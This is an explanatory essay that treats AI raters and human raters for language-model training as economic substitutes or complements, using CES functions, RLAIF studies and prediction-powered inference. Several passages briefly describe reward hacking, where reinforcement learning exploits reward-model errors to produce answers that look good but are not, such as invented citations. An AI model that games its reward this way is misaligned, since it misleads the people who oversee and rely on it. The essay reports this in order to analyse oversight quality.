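# AI and Human Raters in AI Training: Substitutes or Complements?

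## Rating work and the economics of replacing one input with another

Companies that build large language models train and test them partly on ratings, which are judgements of whether an answer is correct, how good it is, or which of two answers is better. A human rater is a person paid to make these judgements. An AI rater, which much of the literature calls an LLM judge, is a model that makes them on its own. People supplied nearly all the ratings for early systems, but AI raters now supply a growing share. Developers have to decide how many ratings of each kind to buy.

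Whether AI and human raters are substitutes or complements is a question about production with two inputs. Economists have had tools for such questions since the 1930s, when they wanted to describe how easily machines could replace workers. Roughly, two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and economists use these tools to measure where.

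### What raters do

The best-known use of human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT's success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

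In the middle step, a human rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model answers. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

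The reward model turns these labels into scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap d between their scores:

P(rater prefers the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what raters like, so without the penalty, training can drift towards answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

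AI can produce ratings itself or help human raters produce them, and the same system can do either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes their fact-checking model, built at Google DeepMind, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The model is an AI rater if the developer uses its verdict as the rating, and an assistant if a person sees its findings and then decides. An AI rater adds a new kind of rating, whereas an assistant changes the cost and quality of each human rating.

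AI ratings are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert puts a single piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and a piece of AI feedback at less than one cent, a gap of at least a hundredfold. But the two kinds of rating seem to fail differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Noise is error that varies from one rating to the next and cancels out in an average, while bias is error that repeats, so buying more of the same ratings doesn't remove it.

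### What the ratings produce

We can treat oversight as a production process. Let H be the number of items that humans rate and M the number that AI raters rate. The output, Q, is the quality of the oversight. Q is hard to define because ratings serve at least three purposes.

When a developer wants one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are accurate, the quality of the ratings is the precision of the estimate (formally, one divided by its variance). When the developer needs the right verdict on each item, for instance to filter harmful examples out of a dataset, quality is the accuracy of the labels. When the ratings go into a reward model, quality depends on how the language model behaves after training.

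The same AI rater can look like a perfect replacement for people by one of these measures and a poor one by another. Suppose an AI rater judges 1,000 answers, failing 50 accurate ones and passing 50 inaccurate ones. Its estimate of the share of accurate answers is exactly correct because the two kinds of error happen to cancel, but 10% of its labels are wrong. Suppose also that the 50 inaccurate answers it passed all contain invented but plausible citations. A reward model trained on those labels will learn to score invented citations highly, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn of this danger of rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good. A claim that AI ratings can or cannot replace human ones is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which output is meant.

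### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

An isoquant is the curve of all combinations of H and M that reach a given level of quality. Its slope at any point is the marginal rate of technical substitution, which is the number of AI ratings needed to replace one human rating without changing quality. The isoquant is a straight line if this rate is 4 everywhere, but it bends sharply if the rate rises from 4 when humans do half the work to 4,000 when they do a hundredth of it.

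The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures that bend. It is the percentage change in the cheapest ratio M/H when the price of a human rating relative to an AI rating rises by one per cent. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a reference page on the history of the idea, John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) introduced it independently, and Abba Lerner soon pointed out that it measures the curvature of the isoquant. The straighter the isoquant, the higher σ is.

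Prices enter a definition about curvature because a developer replaces human ratings with AI ratings only while doing so saves money. Suppose a human rating costs as much as 100 AI ratings, and 40 AI ratings would currently replace it. Each replacement then saves the price of 60 AI ratings. As human ratings grow scarcer, each one becomes harder to replace, until replacing one more would take 100 AI ratings. The marginal rate then equals the price ratio, and further replacement saves nothing. The straighter the isoquant, the more human ratings the developer replaces before reaching that point.

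To calculate anything, it helps to have a formula in which σ is a single fixed number. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow supplied one in 1961, in a paper whose making Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. For rating work, their constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function reads:

Q = A[αH^r + (1−α)M^r]^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1−r)

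A sets the overall scale, α (between 0 and 1) is the weight on human ratings, and r governs how easily one kind of rating replaces the other. (Textbooks disagree about the sign of r. HET Website writes the exponent with a minus, so that σ = 1/(1+r), and readers who compare formulas should check which version they have.) The marginal rate of technical substitution works out as:

AI ratings needed to replace one human rating = [α/(1−α)] × (M/H)^(1/σ)

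So a high σ means that the rate barely moves as AI ratings pile up, and a low σ means that it climbs steeply.

The CES function has constant returns, so doubling H and M doubles Q, but accuracy can't double from 80%. This is less of a problem than it looks, because an isoquant depends only on which combinations of H and M are equally good, so rescaling quality doesn't change σ. A more serious problem is that σ may vary within a real rating process. AI ratings might replace the first 90% of human ratings easily and the last 10% hardly at all, and a single σ would describe that badly.

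### From perfect substitutes to fixed proportions

The cases below use A = 1, α = ½ and a target quality of 100 to keep the numbers small. A mix of 100 human ratings and 100 AI ratings then reaches the target for any value of σ, so every case starts from that mix.

With r = 1, σ is infinite and the function is linear, Q = (H + M)/2. Any mix of 200 ratings gives Q = 100, so the two kinds are perfect substitutes and the developer buys whichever is cheaper. Ratings can be perfect substitutes even if they aren't equally good. Suppose that the aim is to estimate an average score, that every rater is unbiased, and that raters' errors are independent. The precision of the best weighted average (the inverse of its error variance) is then the sum of the precisions of the individual ratings. If the error variance is 4 for an AI rating and 1 for a human rating, total precision is H + M/4, and four AI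 ratings replace one human rating no matter how many have already been replaced. If a human rating costs a dollar, the developer should use only AI raters when an AI rating costs less than 25 cents, and only humans when it costs more.

As r approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, here Q = √(H × M). An example would be a test set whose value is its coverage, which grows with the number of AI ratings, multiplied by its trustworthiness, which grows with the number of human ratings. Meeting the target now requires H × M = 10,000, which allows 100 human and 100 AI ratings, or 10 and 1,000, or 1 and 10,000. The marginal rate equals M/H, so it rises from 1 to 100 to 10,000 across those three mixes.

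As r goes to minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and human and AI ratings become perfect complements, so Q = min(H, M), the smaller of the two numbers. This would happen if an answer were cleared for release only after one human and one AI rater had both passed it. A hundred human ratings and a million AI ratings would then clear only a hundred answers.

The intermediate values matter more in practice. At σ = 2 (r = ½), the target requires √H + √M = 20, so the developer can go from 100 human and 100 AI ratings to 25 and 225, or to 0 and 400. At σ = 0.5 (r = −1), it requires 1/H + 1/M = 0.02. The developer can then go from 100 and 100 to 60 and 300, 55 and 550, or 51 and 2,550, but will always need more than 50 human ratings, however many AI ratings it adds.

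The value of σ therefore determines what happens when AI ratings become very plentiful. If σ is above 1, the developer can reach the target without any human ratings. If it is exactly 1, the number of human ratings can get arbitrarily close to zero, but quality is zero without any. If it is below 1, reaching the target requires a minimum number of human ratings, however many AI ratings there are. *Natural resources and economic growth* (Groth, 2015) describes the same property in environmental economics, where a σ below 1 between clean air and consumer goods limits how far more goods can compensate people for worse air.

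The minimum number of human ratings can be very small, however. In the CES function it equals (Q/A) × α^(σ/(1−σ)). For the target of 100 used here, that comes to 84 human ratings at σ = 0.2, 50 at σ = 0.5, about 6 at σ = 0.8, and a fifth of one rating at σ = 0.9. A σ below 1 therefore means that human ratings can't fall to zero, but a developer may still need very few of them.

Bias of the kind Lambert describes is enough to create a minimum number of human ratings. The precision example, where four AI ratings replaced one human rating, assumed that the AI raters' errors were unrelated. If all the AI ratings also share one error, of unknown direction and with a variance of 0.02, averaging more of them removes their separate errors but leaves the shared one, so the AI ratings can never contribute a precision above 1/0.02 = 50. A target of 100 then needs at least 50 human ratings, while a target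 of 40 needs none, since 800 AI ratings reach it. No CES function behaves like this, because its minimum is a fixed proportion of the target. Still, the pattern seems likely to be common, with AI raters sufficing for rough work and people needed only when the target exceeds what the shared error permits.

### When AI ratings become a hundred times cheaper

A developer who minimises cost sets the marginal rate equal to the price ratio. In the CES function that gives:

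M/H = [((1−α)/α) × (price of a human rating / price of an AI rating)]^σ

If the price of AI ratings falls a hundredfold, the ratio M/H rises by a factor of 100^σ. Because each AI rating now costs a hundredth as much, spending on AI ratings relative to human ones changes by a factor of 100^σ/100. This relative spending rises a hundredfold if σ = 2 but falls to a tenth if σ = 0.5.

Suppose both kinds of rating cost a dollar to begin with. Buying 100 of each then costs 200 dollars, which is the cheapest way to reach the target (at infinite σ, other mixes cost the same). Now let AI ratings fall to one cent, which is close to the actual gap at the lower end of Lambert's prices for human data. The cheapest mix becomes:

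| σ | Human ratings | AI ratings | Spent on humans (dollars) | Spent on AI (dollars) | AI spending relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2.00 | all AI |
| 2 | 0.04 | 392 | 0.04 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 550 | 55.00 | 5.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

(The 0.04 of a human rating at σ = 2 is an artefact of the algebra. Anyone placing the order would round it to zero.)

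In the row for σ = 0.5, AI raters go from doing as many ratings as humans to doing ten times as many, yet their share of spending falls from half to 9%. AI now does most of the rating, but the developer still spends most of its money on people. This is why shares of spending can serve as evidence about σ, while counts of ratings mislead. A second hundredfold fall in the price of AI ratings would hardly change the number of human ratings. The developer would buy 50.5 human ratings and 5,050 AI ratings for a total of 51 dollars. At σ = 1, the same second fall cuts the number of human ratings from 10 to 1.

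Improving an AI rater can have the same effect as lowering its price. If each new AI rating does the job of two old ones, the effect on human ratings is the same as halving the price of AI ratings, and at σ = 0.5 the minimum of 50 does not change. But an improvement that removes some of the AI raters' common error changes the shape of the isoquant. In the precision example above, it lowers the minimum directly, because cutting the variance of the common error from 0.02 to 0.01 lets the AI ratings alone come arbitrarily close to a precision of 100.

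Such improvements also cost money, which gives developers a reason to keep people on even if σ is not low. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build. Each further step in accuracy costs more than the one before, so the firm often leaves some of the work to employees even where full automation is technically possible. For computer vision, they estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for tasks the technology could affect, mostly by automating part of a task.

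The value of σ matters less when a calculation starts from an observed increase in output than when it starts from a fall in price. In *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, the AI evaluation organisation METR uses a CES function to estimate how much more researchers achieve when AI multiplies their code output by about eight. The estimate stays within 3% of 2.83 times for any σ between 0.5 and 2, because two effects of changing σ nearly cancel. They don't cancel when the calculation starts from a fall in price, and the table's human ratings drop from 55 to almost none over the same range of σ.

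### Two meanings of "complement"

In the framework above, humans and AI are complements when σ is low. Research on human-computer interaction uses the word differently. In that field, complementarity means that the human-AI team makes a strictly smaller error than either the human or the AI alone, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out. "Team gain" is a clearer name for this, and it keeps "complement" for the economic meaning. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can settle on an answer that neither member had proposed, so the gain need not come from choosing between two verdicts.

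A team of human and AI raters can outperform either group alone even when the people are easy to replace. In the original precision example, where errors are unrelated, the average of 100 human ratings has a variance of 0.01, as does the average of 400 AI ratings. Pooling the two lowers the variance to 0.005. But σ is infinite here, so the developer could get the same 0.005 by replacing the human ratings with 400 more AI ratings.

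A team gain is compatible with any σ. If an extra rating of either kind does some good, adding human ratings to a set of AI ratings will improve the result, and so will adding AI ratings to a set of human ones. Economists also use "complements" more loosely, for two inputs where more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models software teams in which engineers and AI usage are complements in that sense. In the same model, less predictable AI bills lead the firm to hire fewer engineers and give each of them more AI to use, though the result reverses if the unpredictability grows in step with planned usage. With two inputs and constant returns, this looser complementarity holds at every finite σ, so it can't settle the question either.

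A missing team gain is just as uninformative about σ. An isoquant assumes that the developer combines the ratings well, or at least can ignore the worse source, but actual procedures often combine them badly. Shi and colleagues compared small committees of human raters with AI models on 3,957 safety-related items. The committees were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so choosing perfectly between the two would have raised the score from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. The human ratings therefore contained useful information, but the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested failed to extract it and averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

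Estimating σ requires holding quality fixed while removing human ratings and counting how many AI ratings make up the loss. Experiments on team gain rarely do this. Jain and colleagues found that their AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, a majority vote of humans on 80.6%, and a combination of the two on 89.3%. The team gain of 1.6 points over AI alone is larger than the 0.4 points in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), but the experiment does not show whether additional AI ratings could have produced the same gain. Each AI verdict was already a majority vote over as many as 50 samples from one model, so more samples would probably have repeated the same mistakes. A second AI rater with different weaknesses might have made up the difference, but the comparison did not include one.

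## AI ratings used in place of human ratings

The simplest way to use an AI rater is to give it the human rater's job and change nothing else. Preference labels have the same form whether a human or an AI produces them, so developers can train a reward model on AI labels as they would on human ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

### From a prompt to a preference label

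*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version, built at Google with PaLM 2 models. The AI rater receives written instructions on what makes a good answer, followed by a text and two candidate answers, and writes a short explanation of which answer is better. The developers add that explanation to the prompt, end the prompt with "Preferred Summary=", and record the probabilities that the model would continue with "1" or "2". They repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and average the results. A label might be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, which is more informative than a bare choice because it shows how close the decision was.

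The reward model trains on these labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human ratings.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were the first to train a model this way, in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels of what was harmful. They replaced those labels with roughly ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution.

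Bai and colleagues started from a model that training on human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, this model answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer using a principle, and rewrote it. When a prompt requested help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. Its critique was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer refused and gave that reason. Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

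In the second stage, that model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI rater chose between them by answering a multiple-choice question based on one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. AI labels based on ten principles thus replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that would usually have been collected for harmlessness.

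Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. But this comparison probably overstates the advantage of AI ratings. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, whereas Bai and colleagues told those in the final test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. New human labels collected under that instruction might have worked just as well.

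### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI ratings more directly. They took existing datasets in which people had chosen between two answers, had the large version of PaLM 2 label the pairs again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (about 92,000 pairs), helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue (more than 40,000 pairs each).

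Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from 50%.

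On harmless dialogue the AI labels did better. Evaluators marked 88% of the AI-label model's answers as harmless, against 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the starting model. (This measure can't establish that the AI-label model was the better assistant. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and useless.)

The AI labels were also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's prices at the time, and a human label about 67 cents at Google Cloud's. Labelling all the summary pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI raters and $62,000 with people. These estimates exclude the cost of training human raters or setting up the AI ones. Human labels cost about 11 times as much as AI labels in 2023, and at least 100 times as much at the more recent prices Lambert gives.

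### The case for perfect substitution

One could reasonably argue from this evidence that developers should buy only AI labels, because they are as good as human labels for training and cost far less. Other evidence besides the tied win rates also supports this argument.

The head-to-head test was sensitive enough to detect small differences. Lee and colleagues trained two more summarisers on AI labels that differed only in how they had prompted the rater. One set of labels agreed with human choices 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%, and people preferred summaries from the model trained on the second set 59% of the time. Since the test detected the effect of such a small improvement in the labels, it would probably have detected a large advantage for human labels if there had been one.

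Developers can also compensate for an AI rater's disagreement with human raters by collecting more labels, if the AI's mistakes are random. Suppose it labels 78% of pairs correctly. It will still choose the better answer more often than the worse one, so enough labels will reveal which is better. If random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, the number of labels needed for a close pair rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². With e = 0.22, about 3.2 AI labels provide as much information as one error-free label. This ratio stays the same however many labels the developer replaces, so the isoquant is a straight line. At 6 cents each, 3.2 AI labels cost 19 cents, less than a third of the price of one human label, and human labels also contain errors.

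Even a poor AI rater was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the summariser trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the summariser trained on the large rater's labels.

AI raters are also more consistent. With random sampling switched off, a model gives a pair nearly the same rating every time, while human raters of the Reddit summaries agreed with each other only 73–77% of the time. If developers change their minds about what makes a good answer, they can edit the instructions and relabel everything, which was one of Bai and colleagues' reasons for trying the method. With human raters, they would have to pay for new labels.

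AI ratings are also cheap enough for some uses that nobody would pay people to do. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, an AI rater replaces the reward model and scores every answer from 1 to 10 during training. Their summarisation runs made eight passes over nearly 117,000 posts, so the rater had almost a million summaries to score. People preferred the results 60% of the time over those of the standard method with a rater of the same size. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as training makes the language model's answers less like those.

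According to Lambert, developers have since extended AI ratings from preference labels to evaluation and, more recently, to rubric-based rewards, in which an AI rater scores answers against written criteria. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

### Two ends of an isoquant

In the terms of the previous section, Lee and colleagues measured the two ends of an isoquant. They compared a model that used only human labels with one that used only AI labels, and quality was about the same on two of the three tasks. In a CES function with σ at 1 or below, quality is zero without human ratings, so the result counts against strong complementarity, at least for these tasks and this level of quality.

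The isoquant may be curved even if human labels and AI labels can each reach the same target alone. Suppose a target takes either 400 human labels or 400 AI labels. If the two kinds are perfect substitutes, every mix needs 400 labels in total. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, a mix of 100 human and 100 AI labels is enough. The two isoquants have the same endpoints, so only an experiment with mixtures can distinguish them.

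Lee and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summariser beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which is not a significant difference. Adding AI labels to a full set of human ones therefore brought no improvement. My best guess is that the reward model already had as many labels as it could use.

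If performance had already levelled off with both kinds of label, half as many of either might have done equally well, and we can learn little from the tie about how many AI labels it takes to replace one human label. Measuring that would require training on a series of smaller sets, but Lee and colleagues used the full sets throughout.

Training with AI ratings still involved people. Lee and colleagues chose the AI rater's instructions by testing them against several thousand human labels, and people judged the finished models.

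The tie between AI and human ratings was also found at only one level of quality. Summarising Reddit posts with a small model from 2023 is not a high standard, and AI ratings alone may not be enough to reach a higher one.

### Why more ratings do not remove a bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old model's, and the true figure is near 50%. With H human ratings, the standard error is 50/√H percentage points, so 400 ratings give a standard error of 2.5 points. Now suppose an AI rater has the same random error per rating, but also a bias of b points towards one of the models. With M AI ratings, the expected squared error is:

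2,500/M + b²

The 400 human ratings have a squared error of 2.5², or 6.25. If the AI rater's bias is 1 point, the bias adds 1 to its squared error, so the random part must fall to 5.25 to match the human ratings. That takes 2,500/5.25, or about 476 AI ratings. If the bias is 3 points, it adds 9 by itself, so no number of AI ratings will match the 400 human ones.

How good a substitute the AI rater is depends on how much precision the developer wants:

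| Human ratings | Standard error (points) | AI ratings needed, bias of 1 point | AI ratings needed, bias of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 104 | 156 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 278 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 476 | impossible |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 4,444 | impossible |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | impossible | impossible |

The limit arrives abruptly. If an AI rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the rater with a 1-point bias is the cheaper choice for any job that would take up to 2,475 human ratings. At 2,500 it can't do the job at any price. (All this assumes that the developer leaves the bias in place. A modest number of human ratings can estimate it and subtract it, as the next section explains.)

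Biases that shift a win rate by several points are easy to find in AI raters. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their large AI rater chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and it chose the first position in 94% of those cases. If the summaries in those pairs were equally good, a developer who always showed the new model's summary first would add about 8 points to its win rate. The developer can correct this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. This requires no human ratings, because we already know that the order shouldn't matter.

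Length is harder to correct for, since a longer summary may actually be better. Human raters seem to have a similar weakness. Adjusting for length lowered both summarisers' win rates over the starting model by 12 points, from 73% to 61% with human labels and from 71% to 59% with AI labels. Human ratings have biases too, although they are the usual standard for measuring an AI rater's bias.

Comparing answers removes the bias of a rater who is equally lenient towards all of them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that adding the same amount to every score in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model leaves all the preferences unchanged. Comparisons don't remove a bias towards long or confident answers, which does more harm in training than in a survey because reinforcement learning can exploit the error.

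Asking the same AI rater about the same pair many times doesn't help much. Lee and colleagues sampled several explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting verdicts. Averaging sixteen samples matched human choices no more often than averaging four, and both matched them less often than a single verdict produced without random sampling.

### Agreement with people by kind of task

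AI raters perform closest to human raters, and sometimes better, on tasks with fairly clear standards. When Lee and colleagues used an AI to compare summaries, it agreed with human choices 78% of the time with their best prompt, slightly more than the 73–77% of the time that people agree with each other. This difference may not be real, because they tested the AI only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, while the human figure is an estimate for the whole dataset.

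Fact-checking is a better example of AI raters outperforming people. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues described in the previous section, the AI rater beat a majority vote of humans by about seven points. The AI rater can score higher than the people it might replace because the standard is whether the sentence is accurate, not agreement with human raters, which would count any improvement on their judgement as an error.

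In dialogue, AI labels from the best prompts agreed with human labels on which reply was more helpful in 69% of pairs and on which was safer in 72%. Yet people rated the model trained on the AI safety labels as more harmless than the one trained on human safety labels. Some of the disagreements over safety may have been mistakes by the human raters.

Experts often disagree about open-ended professional work. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 business specialists write 413 questions based on real cases and judge six models' answers. One question took an evaluator about five hours, and the project took more than 4,000 hours, so an AI rater that could do this work would save a lot of time. Arnal and colleagues used an AI grader to screen draft questions quickly, but they conclude that automatic measures fall short of expert judgement on such tasks. However, when two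 experts ranked the same answers, their rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.34, which means they put roughly two-thirds of pairs in the same order. An AI rater that matched one expert on two-thirds of pairs would agree with that expert about as often as a second expert does.

The widest gap is in judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% for judgements the researchers made with strong confidence. *TASTE* then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

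On those pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test is better at showing that models trail experts than at ranking the models. The human figure is also approximate, because it often compares scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time, which would widen the gap between models and researchers.

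Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but they scored near chance at predicting these preferences. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. It is less certain that today's models are poor judges of research, since the labels record what experts preferred, not which projects would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

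Whether using more AI raters could make up for a 60% success rate depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If 13 AI raters were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 77% of the time, the same as the estimate for researchers. If all 13 were wrong about the same pairs, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time, and adding more raters that made the same mistakes wouldn't help.

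## Correcting AI ratings with a small human sample

A few human ratings let a developer measure an AI rater's bias, which buying more AI ratings doesn't remove. The developer has the AI rate every item and pays people to rate a random sample of the same items. The developer measures the bias by subtracting the human average from the AI's average on that sample, then subtracts the bias from the AI's average for the whole set.

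Suppose an AI rater passes 80% of 2,000 answers as accurate. People check a random 100 of the 2,000 and pass 70, whereas the AI passed 78 of the same 100. The AI looks 8 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 72%. This is higher than the 70% from the human sample alone because the sample seems to contain a slightly lower share of accurate answers than the full set, since the AI passed 78% of the sample but 80% of the full set.

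### The estimator and its error

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, although survey statisticians had long used similar corrections. Its general form is:

estimate = (human average on the sample) + λ × (AI average on all M items − AI average on the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the AI ratings. The example used λ = 1, and λ = 0 would ignore the AI. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate of what people would have said about all M items. Because the sample is random, the AI's expected average on it equals its average on the full set, so the term in brackets is zero on average, however lenient or harsh the AI is.

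Setting λ = 1 can be worse than throwing the AI ratings away. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the AI ratings is more than twice their covariance with the human ratings. For yes/no verdicts where half the answers pass and errors are equally common in both directions, that means agreement below 75%. The AI raters that Lee and colleagues used for dialogue, at 69% and 72%, would have fallen short. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by choosing λ from the data, which in large samples never does worse than human ratings alone. The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human ratings from AI ratings, and it gives:

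variance of the estimate = s² × [(1 − R²)/H + R²/M]

Here s² is the variance of human ratings across items, and R² is the squared correlation between human and AI ratings of the same items. The AI rater predicts a share R² of the variance in human ratings. The developer can average the predicted part over all M items, but the rest only over the H items that people rated.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this formula to plan how many human and AI ratings to buy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes/no ratings, no other unbiased estimator that treats the AI rater as a black box does better with the same random samples.

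### An elasticity of one-half

We can measure quality, Q, as the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without any AI. The variance is then s²/Q, and the isoquant is:

1/Q = (1 − R²)/H + R²/M, with M at least as large as H

This is a CES function with A = 1, a weight on human ratings of α = 1 − R², and r = −1. The elasticity of substitution is therefore σ = 1/(1 − r) = 1/2. (This reading follows from the published formula. Kim and Dorner and colleagues do not discuss elasticities.)

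A better AI rater shifts weight from human ratings to AI ratings, but σ stays at one-half for any R² between 0 and 1. Because σ is below 1, human input cannot fall below Q(1 − R²).

Kim's main example has a target worth 200 human ratings and an R² of 0.7. With AI ratings of 2,000 items, about 65 human ratings are enough. The table follows the same isoquant, with illustrative prices of $10 for a human rating and one cent for an AI rating:

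| Human ratings | AI ratings needed | AI ratings to replace one more human rating | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.4 | $2,002 |
| 150 | 233 | 1 | $1,502 |
| 100 | 350 | 5 | $1,004 |
| 80 | 560 | 21 | $806 |
| 65 | 1,820 | 336 | $668 |
| 61 | 8,540 | 8,400 | $695 |
| 60 | impossible | – | – |

No number of AI ratings can replace the last sixty human ratings, though the first hundred are easy to replace. The cheapest mix is about 63 human ratings and 3,040 AI ratings, which costs about $660, compared with $2,000 for human ratings alone. 95% of the $660 pays for the human ratings, which cover only 2% of the items.

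From there, cheaper AI ratings hardly help. Even if they were free, the cost would fall only to $600, the price of the 60 human ratings still needed. Raising R² from 0.7 to 0.8 would cut the cost to about $450. A developer who uses this correction should therefore care much more about how well the AI rater predicts human ratings than about its price.

The correction allows AI ratings to be used for some jobs they could not do alone. In the earlier survey example, an AI rater with a bias of 1 point could never match the accuracy of 2,500 human ratings. With the correction and an R² of 0.7, it can do so using a little over 750 human ratings. The size of the bias then matters only to the extent that it lowers R².

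For rougher work, the correction may not be worth the human ratings it requires. Without correction, 476 ratings from the same AI rater matched 400 human ones, whereas the corrected version would need at least 120 human ratings. Those 120 ratings remove the need to know the AI rater's bias in advance. The value of one-half thus applies when the developer assumes nothing about that bias.

### From agreement to savings

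Studies usually report how often AI and human raters agree, not R². For yes/no verdicts where half the answers pass and the AI errs equally often in both directions, an agreement rate of a gives:

R² = (2a − 1)²

For the same target of 200 and the same prices, this works out as follows:

| Agreement | R² | Minimum human ratings | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 192 | $1,945 |
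| 68% | 0.13 | 174 | $1,784 |
| 78% | 0.31 | 137 | $1,432 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 102 | $1,084 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 38 | $431 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 8 | $106 |

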